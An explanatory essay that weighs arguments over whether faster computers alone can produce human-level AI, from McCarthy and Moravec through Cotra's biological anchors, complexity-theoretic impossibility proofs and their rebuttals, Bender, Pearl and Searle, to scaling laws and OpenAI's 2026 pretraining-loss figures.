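John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those machines ran at about a million instructions a second, a hundred million times slower than Moravec's estimate for the brain. McCarthy could be right only if intelligence needs far less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith's work doesn't rule that out, because the amount of computation the brain uses doesn't tell us the minimum needed, but nobody has written a program that comes close to proving it.

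McCarthy also argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mental mechanisms that make the task easy. His example was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007. He thought this was because people divide the board into smaller battles and then work out how they interact, while programs treat the position as a whole. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 even though its designers had not written that technique into it and, by McCarthy's standard, still did not understand how people play Go.

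In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), the robotics professor Alan Winfield disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would outsmart people by 2029. Winfield wrote that Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, "will not help". He compared computing power to the marble in a cathedral. Builders need a great deal of it, but they also need a design and the know-how to carry it out. He expected that engineers would first need whole new theories of intelligence and of how it develops.

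Moravec took the opposite view. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He accused McCarthy and other pioneers of a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious thought. In his view, most human ability is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of calculation.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged this argument by asking why, if computing power determines the pace of progress, we shouldn't fire nearly all the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a computer that costs as much as they do, the price of computing halves every year, and their computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. Firing half of them would pay for machines twice as fast and bring the date forward by one year. Firing all but ten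 would bring it forward by about six years, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in the remaining 14. He said many advances depend on luck, which requires enough attempts.

So even Moravec thought the field needed discoveries as well as speed. His stronger point is that cheap computing makes discoveries easier, because researchers can test more ideas. Winfield's comparison fails here, because a pile of marble doesn't help an architect find a design, while engineers can use a computer to try thousands of learning methods and keep the ones that work. Training itself uses calculation to produce, in Carlsmith's words, "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

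AI companies now use much of their computing power for experiments to find out which training recipes work best, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that a single site could by then repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. With that much capacity, a company can keep testing ideas even after many have failed.

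Grok 4 also gives the sceptics some support. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked better methods that other companies had found. If so, its size alone did not make up for the missing methods, although the other companies probably needed a lot of computing power to find them.

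### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used brain estimates to predict when AGI would arrive. Her 2020 forecast became known as "biological anchors" because it tied the amount of training an AGI would need to quantities from biology. One anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and a far larger one was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Her central estimate for AGI's arrival was in the 2050s.

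Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, reduces the method to asking how much compute it would take to train an AGI and how fast the industry's supply of compute is growing. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading models has since grown about fivefold a year. The table gives the resulting date for three invented targets. The last column assumes that better methods also halve the compute needed every year.

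| FLOP needed to train AGI | Growth in compute alone | With better methods too |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 10^35 | 2037 | 2032 |
| 10^40 | 2044 | 2037 |

While compute grows this fast, misjudging the target by a factor of 100,000 moves the date by only seven years. If compute just doubled each year, the same mistake would move it by about 17 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach as a "trick that never works". He argued that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. How much compute AGI needs depends on how good the method is, and in 2020 nobody knew what the method would be. The energy figures illustrate his point, since a prediction of Grok 4's electricity use based on a brain's would have been wrong by a factor of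 tens of thousands.

Alexander judges that Cotra's premises were "impressively correct" but that her conclusion was about twenty years too late. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) version of the essay, he credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the benefits of scaling, but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He is comparing her date with newer forecasts, since the 2050s have not come and people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

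Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. One explanation is that she underestimated how fast better methods would reduce the compute needed, because the only study of the question at the time gave a figure that was much too low. Another is that social pressure nudged her towards a respectable-sounding date. A commenter who suggested this noted that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of improvement in methods. Nobody can test the second explanation properly. The first, if right, is awkward for the sceptics, because it means that forecasters had the hardware about right and the field learned to use it faster than they expected.

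### A worm with 302 neurons

One way to build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence would be to copy a brain. Arthur Samuel dismissed this because too little was known about how neurons connect. Biologists have since mapped these connections for one animal, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections between them. The map took more than a dozen years to make and has been available since 1986.

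In 2020, 34 years later, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

Slow computers can't be the explanation. Carlsmith's most generous estimate for a human neuron is a million FLOP a second. At that rate, simulating the worm would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP a second, and the $10,000 chip of 2020 could have simulated 300,000 worms at once. Even if worm neurons needed a thousand times more computation than he allowed for human ones, the chip could still have simulated 300.

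A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out most of what the connections do. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B, and B connects to a muscle. If both connections are excitatory, meaning that a signal makes the next cell more likely to respond, then activity in A makes the muscle contract. If the second connection is inhibitory, activity in A makes the muscle relax. The two circuits look the same on the diagram. If each of 7,000 connections could be either excitatory or inhibitory, there are 2^7000 possible combinations, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Biologists can rule out most of them, but only by using evidence that isn't in the diagram.

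Connections also differ in strength, and the strengths change with recent activity, which is part of how animals learn. A map of one worm at one moment would therefore be incomplete even if it included every strength. Neurons also release some chemicals that spread through the surrounding space instead of following the wiring, and these alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells. To model all this, researchers would have to measure it in a living animal, and Carlsmith explains that they can't record from all of even one neuron's synapses at once.

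Better instruments might not be enough. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a simple chip from the 1970s. They could observe and alter any part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information, which its designers understood completely.

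The worm is the best example for the view that the field has enough hardware and too little knowledge, but the missing knowledge is about worms. Without it, researchers can't copy a nervous system, but no one built AlphaGo or GPT-4 that way.

### Birds and aircraft

People who think AI can do without brain science often compare it to flight. Aircraft don't flap their wings, and engineers didn't have to understand feathers to build them. McCarthy held a similar view of AI. He distinguished between studying people and studying the problems the world presents. He expected both approaches to succeed eventually, though in 2007 he called it a race in which "both racers seem to be walking".

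The comparison shows that a machine can match an animal's ability without copying the animal. But aircraft builders could measure a model wing's lift in a wind tunnel and know at once whether a new shape was better. AI researchers have many tests for particular skills but no agreed measure of general intelligence. McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. Engineers can therefore improve a machine's test scores for years and remain unsure how much closer it is to general intelligence.

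Aircraft also can't do everything that birds do. An airliner can't land on a branch, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. This doesn't matter to passengers who only want to get somewhere quickly, but it would matter a great deal if the aim were to match all of a bird's abilities, and general intelligence requires a range of abilities. Current language models still lack continual learning, for example. Engineers may find their own way to add it, but for now brains are the only working examples to study.

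## Arguments that no amount of computing is enough

Estimates of the brain's computing power are based on the assumption that a fast enough computer could do any mental task, given the right software. Some critics reject that assumption. One group of researchers claims to have proved that nobody could train such software on any hardware in a realistic amount of time. Others argue that computer programs lack something people have, such as a grasp of meaning or of cause and effect.

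### Work that doubles with every detail

No improvement in hardware would be enough to solve some problems. Suppose a machine has to choose the right behaviour in situations that differ in yes-or-no details, such as whether it is raining or whether a door is open. One detail gives 2 situations, two details give 4, and *n* details give 2^n. If the right behaviour in one situation gives no clue to the right behaviour in any other, the machine has to examine each situation separately. The table shows how long that takes at two speeds.

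| Details | Situations | At 10^18 situations a second | At 10^24 situations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10^18 | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| 80 | 10^24 | 14 days | 1 second |
| 100 | 10^30 | 40,000 years | 15 days |
| 200 | 10^60 | 5 × 10^34 years | 5 × 10^28 years |

If each added detail doubles the work, a machine that is a million times faster than another can handle only 20 more details in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If computing power grew fivefold every year, as the training compute of leading models recently has, the machine could handle a little over two more details each year. Chess search grows in a similar way, and programs play well only because they can ignore nearly all the possible lines of play.

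Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^3, and intractable if no such method exists. For 200 details, n^3 is 8 million steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Modern encryption depends on this kind of growth. A common type of key has 128 binary digits, and trying every possible key at 10^18 keys a second would take about 11 trillion years. Designers choose codes in which a nearly correct key gives no sign of being close, so a codebreaker can't gradually improve a guess.

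Most problems that seem hard were not designed to be hard, and nobody knows for certain that they are. In sudoku, an example from Quanta Magazine (2023), checking a finished grid is easy, but finding the solution seems to require trying many possibilities. The class NP contains the problems whose answers are easy to check, and P contains those that are easy to solve. If the two classes were the same, there would be fast methods for solving sudoku, breaking encryption and much else. Most experts think the classes are different, but no one has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says its author does not expect a proof in his lifetime from people or machines.

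### The claimed proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build AGI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia must use these samples to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves roughly as people do.

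The samples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper grants that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

The program doesn't have to be very human-like either. Call the set of all possible behaviours B, and the set of things people might do in a situation *s* B_s. The program A is good enough if

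probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing, *n* is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and five of them are human-like. Guessing succeeds 5% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/n^2, the program needs to succeed only 5.01% of the time.

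Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable. Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for every problem in NP. The argument then runs as follows:

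1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give the strings to the method as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test each program it produces on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats coin-tossing, a perfect program must exist, since otherwise no short program could have done so. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, since the method would have found something better than chance.
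5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, the learning method cannot exist.

The paper concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. It also argues that engineers could not build the mind one ability at a time, because a fast way of making the parts and joining them would also solve the intractable problem. Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, wrote that there would never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning.

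### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in this argument. The learning method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could succeed on human behaviour and still fail on those strings and labels (Guerzhoy, 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*). The proof shows only that, if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, every fast learning method fails on some source of data. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s.

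He also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in the ImageNet collection". The proof would then imply that no one can train a computer to label those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

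A simplified version of that last example shows that the difficulty of learning depends on how the pictures are labelled, not just on how many are possible. A picture made of 20 by 20 black or white pixels can take 2^400 forms, or about 10^120. If somebody labelled every picture by tossing a coin, a learner would have to see nearly all of them to predict the labels well. But if the label depends on whether white pixels outnumber black ones, a learner that starts by counting pixels needs only a few examples, because it is built to find that pattern.

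A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Human behaviour has many patterns that a suitable bias can exploit. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general. For example, deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP, but it is easy if each condition involves only two variables.

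Someone could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour with no usable pattern. For example, no learner could predict messages that people encrypt with secret random keys. But other people couldn't predict them without the key either, so this failure would hardly make a machine less human-like. People usually write down the intermediate steps of long calculations, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier task.

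Children are another problem for the claim. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then a child's brain, including everything it inherits, is the kind of learning method they allow Dr. Ingenia to use. Children learn to behave like other people from limited experience. At least one method is therefore good enough for this task, although engineers may not find it.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) makes the related argument that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then evolution produced humans by an almost impossibly lucky accident. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no process could feasibly produce such creatures. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not have to learn from samples of human behaviour.

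So the theorem does not apply to real AI systems unless someone proves that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest have since continued to criticise the use of AI to explain the mind. In an article from Radboud University, where both work, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. That may be a fair criticism of using AI as a theory of the mind. But tide tables predict very well, so a machine could also match what people do without explaining human thought.

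No theorem has settled whether engineers can find a learning method that suits the world people live in. So far they have searched mainly by trial and error. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes the field's progress as largely "performance-driven iteration" without the theory that usually comes before reliable technology. The worst cases remain as hard as ever, but they may not matter much in practice. According to Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that would follow if P equaled NP, without breaking encryption.

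In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) defend a different impossibility claim, that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They stress that the world is non-ergodic, which roughly means that past averages can be a poor guide to the future. They also reject high benchmark scores as evidence against their claim, arguing that test questions leak into training data, tests contain flaws and companies optimise for the scores.

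These are reasonable complaints about benchmarks, but a weakness of the impossibility claim is that people can't model the world accurately either, and they manage well enough to count as intelligent. A machine could be as capable as a person without predicting everything that person does, just as two doctors can be equally good without being able to predict each other's decisions.

### Form without meaning

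Many well-known objections to language models don't mention intractability. Guerzhoy translated a number of them into the terms of computer science and found that surprisingly many amount to claiming that a model could not learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. Evidence about what models learn can therefore count for or against these objections.

The linguist Emily Bender argues that language models learn the form of language, meaning which words tend to go with which, but not what the words refer to. She and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is chasing her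 and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is and can't help.

In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that produce text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Guerzhoy reads this as comparing them to n-gram models, a much older kind of model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, using counts of the sequences in its training text.

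An n-gram model can't learn to add. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so almost none of the sums appear in any text, and a model that only counts sequences can't work out the rest. A model that reliably adds new pairs must have learned something closer to a procedure. Guerzhoy suggests that comparing a language model to an n-gram model is roughly right early in training, and becomes less accurate as the language model trains longer on more text.

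The octopus story and the parrot comparison both predict that a language model will fail when it needs something it can't piece together from familiar text. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks, but that is weak evidence against the prediction, because people have written a great deal about bears and the octopus story itself is online. Disproving an open conjecture is better evidence, because a machine can't copy the result or reach it just by stitching together familiar phrases. The blog Computational Complexity calls AI's disproof of a conjecture about unit distances by the mathematician Paul Erdős an impressive achievement, but adds that AI has made no progress on hundreds of other problems.

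Bender and Koller also made the stronger claim that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". On their account, meaning connects words to something outside language, and text contains only words. This claim applies less directly to models that also train on images and sound. Whether good answers from a text-only model would be evidence that it has learned meaning depends on how "meaning" is defined. If meaning requires direct contact with the things words refer to, no answer could show that the model has learned it.

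### Patterns without causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, has said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, such as language models. Pearl objects that a system can learn which things occur together without learning what would happen if somebody intervened.

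An invented example shows the difference. Two hundred patients have a disease, half mildly and half severely, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 19 of 20 recovered (95%) | 72 of 80 recovered (90%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
| All patients | 59 of 100 recovered (59%) | 80 of 100 recovered (80%) |

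A system that looks only at the bottom row will correctly predict that a patient who took the drug is less likely to have recovered. If it concludes that doctors should stop using the drug, it will be wrong, because the drug helps in both groups. To estimate what would happen if everyone took it, weight the recovery rate in each group by the group's share of all patients:

- everyone takes the drug: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%
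- nobody takes it: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The calculation is right only if, within each group, the patients who took the drug were otherwise similar to those who didn't. The table can't show whether they were. Finding out requires an experiment or knowledge of how the doctors chose who got the drug.

Pearl is right about systems that only observe. But a language model's training text includes the results of experiments and many statements about what causes what, so the model can learn about interventions that other people have made. A model can also make its own interventions. AlphaGo Zero chose its own moves and observed the results. A language model that changes a line of code and runs the program to see whether the bug is gone is running a small experiment. Pearl's argument is strongest where a model can neither experiment nor find the answer in what people have written.

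A fairly clear test of this is to ask models about the effects of actions in unfamiliar systems. Solving the drug example would prove little, because statistics textbooks contain many problems like it. If models kept failing on unfamiliar systems even when they could experiment, Pearl's criticism would apply to them. Success would show that they can use causal knowledge, however they acquired it.

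### Understanding and performance

Bishop goes further than Pearl. In his 2021 review, he argues that a machine that merely computes "cannot understand anything at all", causes included, so adding causal reasoning would not help. He draws on the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose.

In his Chinese room argument, published in 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that any Chinese speaker would find good, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer does only what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could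 memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

Whoever is right, Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task. He assumes that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a native speaker's, so test results can't refute his argument. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". A machine could meet an economic definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, without being a mind in his sense.

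Penrose's argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules for proving statements about arithmetic, one can construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". The rules can't prove it, because a proof would make it false, so the statement is true. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that it is true, so their thinking can't consist of following those rules, or the rules of any computer program. He suspects that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce.

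The argument's weak point is that a mathematician can know the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind, and people often contradict themselves. The argument also has little to do with the mathematics that people publish. If mathematicians can write out a theorem's proof in full from accepted axioms, a computer could in principle find the same proof by searching. The search might take far too long because the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length, but Gödel's theorem doesn't address that problem.

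Tests can provide evidence for or against some of Bishop's claims. He complains that there has been almost no progress in getting machines to "seamlessly apply knowledge from one domain into another". He also objects that neural networks represent things as points in a mathematical space, where distance measures similarity, even though many things in the world have no natural order. He asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be, and concludes that classical neural networks are best suited to numerical data. Language models represent every token as a point in such a space, yet they handle language much better than his conclusion would suggest.

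His complaint about transferring knowledge was accurate for AlphaZero, which needed a separately trained copy for each game. It is less accurate for GPT-5, a single model that can do many kinds of mental work, though it can't store new long-term memories. Even if GPT-5 had failed at everything, the Chinese room argument could not have explained why, because the man in the room answers every question correctly.

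## Language models: what more computing bought

It takes experiments to learn whether engineers can find a learning method that suits the world people live in, and language models are the largest experiment so far. Since 2019, companies have repeated roughly the same training procedure with more and more computation, and some have published how well the resulting models predict text. We can use these results to test, fairly directly, the claim that a faster computer only does stupid things sooner.

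### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of the task, usually by a wide margin.

His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. In the 1970s, researchers built speech recognition programs around what they knew of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. These programs lost to statistical ones that used less knowledge of speech and more computation. In image recognition, programs looked for edges and other shapes chosen by programmers, until neural networks that learned their own features outperformed them.

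Sutton argues that hand-built knowledge helps quickly and then stops helping. Adding rules soon improves a program, but after that it gets better only as fast as people can write more rules, while computation gets cheaper every year. The rules also tend to complicate a program in ways that keep it from making good use of a faster machine. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows.

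He agrees with the sceptics that the contents of the mind are far too complicated for anyone to write down. But he concludes that researchers should build methods that can discover those contents instead of trying to write them down, whereas the sceptics conclude that machine intelligence must wait for a better theory.

The lesson doesn't apply to every program, as Deep Blue and the n-gram models showed. Somebody has to find a method that turns computation into ability.

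The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. The networks that transformed image recognition work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Without that design, a network would have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each position. People also collected and labelled the photographs. Brooks was right about all this, but designing a network to recognise a cat in any position requires much less knowledge of what cats look like than describing one in rules.

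### A formula for diminishing returns

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that their predictions improved along smooth curves. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind summed up the pattern, now called a scaling law, in one formula:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the model's log-perplexity, its average surprise at the next token of text it was not trained on. If the model gives the right token a probability of *p*, its surprise is −ln(*p*), which is 0 when *p* is 100%, about 0.69 when *p* is 50% and about 2.3 when *p* is 10%. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.

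No model's log-perplexity can fall below E, because text is not fully predictable. If every token were decided by a fair coin toss, even a perfect predictor would give the right token a probability of only 50%, and its log-perplexity would be 0.69. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training text. Both shrink as the model and its training data grow.

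Hoffmann's team got some of the constants wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the team's data from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted it badly. Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the two penalties are 0.160 and 0.153, so L is about 2.13. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Each row of the table has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens of the row above, so it takes a hundred times the compute.

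| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Log-perplexity | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.08 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute gains less than half as much as the one before. The last row uses nearly six times as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and leaves only 0.06 to gain before the floor. (It also extrapolates a long way, since Hoffmann's team fitted the formula mostly to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.)

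A bigger model can't make up for too little text, either. With 200 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a log-perplexity of 1.97, slightly worse than the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion.

The table shows companies paying a hundred times more for a gain of 0.08. Whether the sceptics are right that this is almost nothing depends on what such a gain is worth.

### How small gains become new abilities

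Log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, nearly all the text is routine, and the answer might take up one token in 200. Suppose a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90% and changes in no other way. The negative log of that probability falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Averaged over 200 tokens, this lowers the model's log-perplexity by only 0.011, even though the model has gone from usually wrong to usually right.

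Tasks with many steps magnify small gains too. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 97% per step it succeeds 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Someone who tested only the whole task would see the ability appear rather suddenly, although the model had improved gradually.

Test scores can follow a regular curve as well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and found that the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several popular tests followed a simple power law in training compute. As a hypothetical example, if −ln(accuracy) halved with each tenfold increase in compute, a model that started at 20% accuracy would reach 45%, 67% and 82% after one, two and three such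 increases.

The step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 is the closest thing to a clean test of the speed claim. OpenAI kept almost the same network design but used more than a hundred times as many parameters and more text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples. Given three English words with their Spanish translations, then a fourth English word, it would usually supply the Spanish. It did this without any change to its weights, and nobody had programmed it to learn from examples in this way.

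Adding computing power to a nearly fixed method has produced new abilities, so the speed claim is false for this method. But engineers cannot tell from the formula or the curves which abilities to expect, even when they can forecast log-perplexity fairly well. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular skills would appear at particular levels of log-perplexity.

### OpenAI's series

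Pachocki's post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, before any post-training. OpenAI tested all the models on the same data, which it had kept out of their training. The post treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of prediction error. Machine-learning software normally calculates this loss with natural logarithms. If OpenAI did too, raising *e* to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability that a model assigned to the right token.

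| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Strong mathematics and cybersecurity |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, so a model that assigns a probability of 90% to one correct token and 10% to the next has a typical probability of 30%. If the logarithms were base 2 instead, GPT-3.5's figure would be 50% and the last row's 57%, but the order would not change.

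The gain from 37% to 45% compounds over a passage. Lowering log-perplexity by 0.19 makes a model assign about 1.2 times as much probability to each token, and so about 180 million times as much to a passage of 100 tokens.

The scores can't be compared with those in the scaling-law table because OpenAI's test data comes from its own code, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose. No one knows the floor for this data either. Mint's *Explained* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki pointed out. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would have removed about half of the avoidable surprise if the floor were 0.6, but little more than a quarter if it were 0.3.

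According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he says OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be. He proposed that companies agree on levels they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded with the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for limits. One reason for caution is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

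### Why the curve bent in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological-anchors forecast had put AGI in the 2050s, analysed OpenAI's figures with colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of 13 models, one for before February 2026 and one for after. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the old rate and eight and a half months at the new one.

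OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, barely improved for a long time, and then improved quickly again, so the change was less orderly than "seven times as fast" suggests. The score dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, and those models came out at most about a year apart. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had about the same score. The recent rate looks less extraordinary compared with the early rate than with the average from 2022 to 2025.

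In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), an anonymous LessWrong commenter, offers a mundane explanation. gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements that it could not yet fully use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as combining two years of research. In this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems with large training runs, it also had plenty of room to make them bigger. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

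In a footnote to Pachocki's post, which The Free Press Journal summarises, OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

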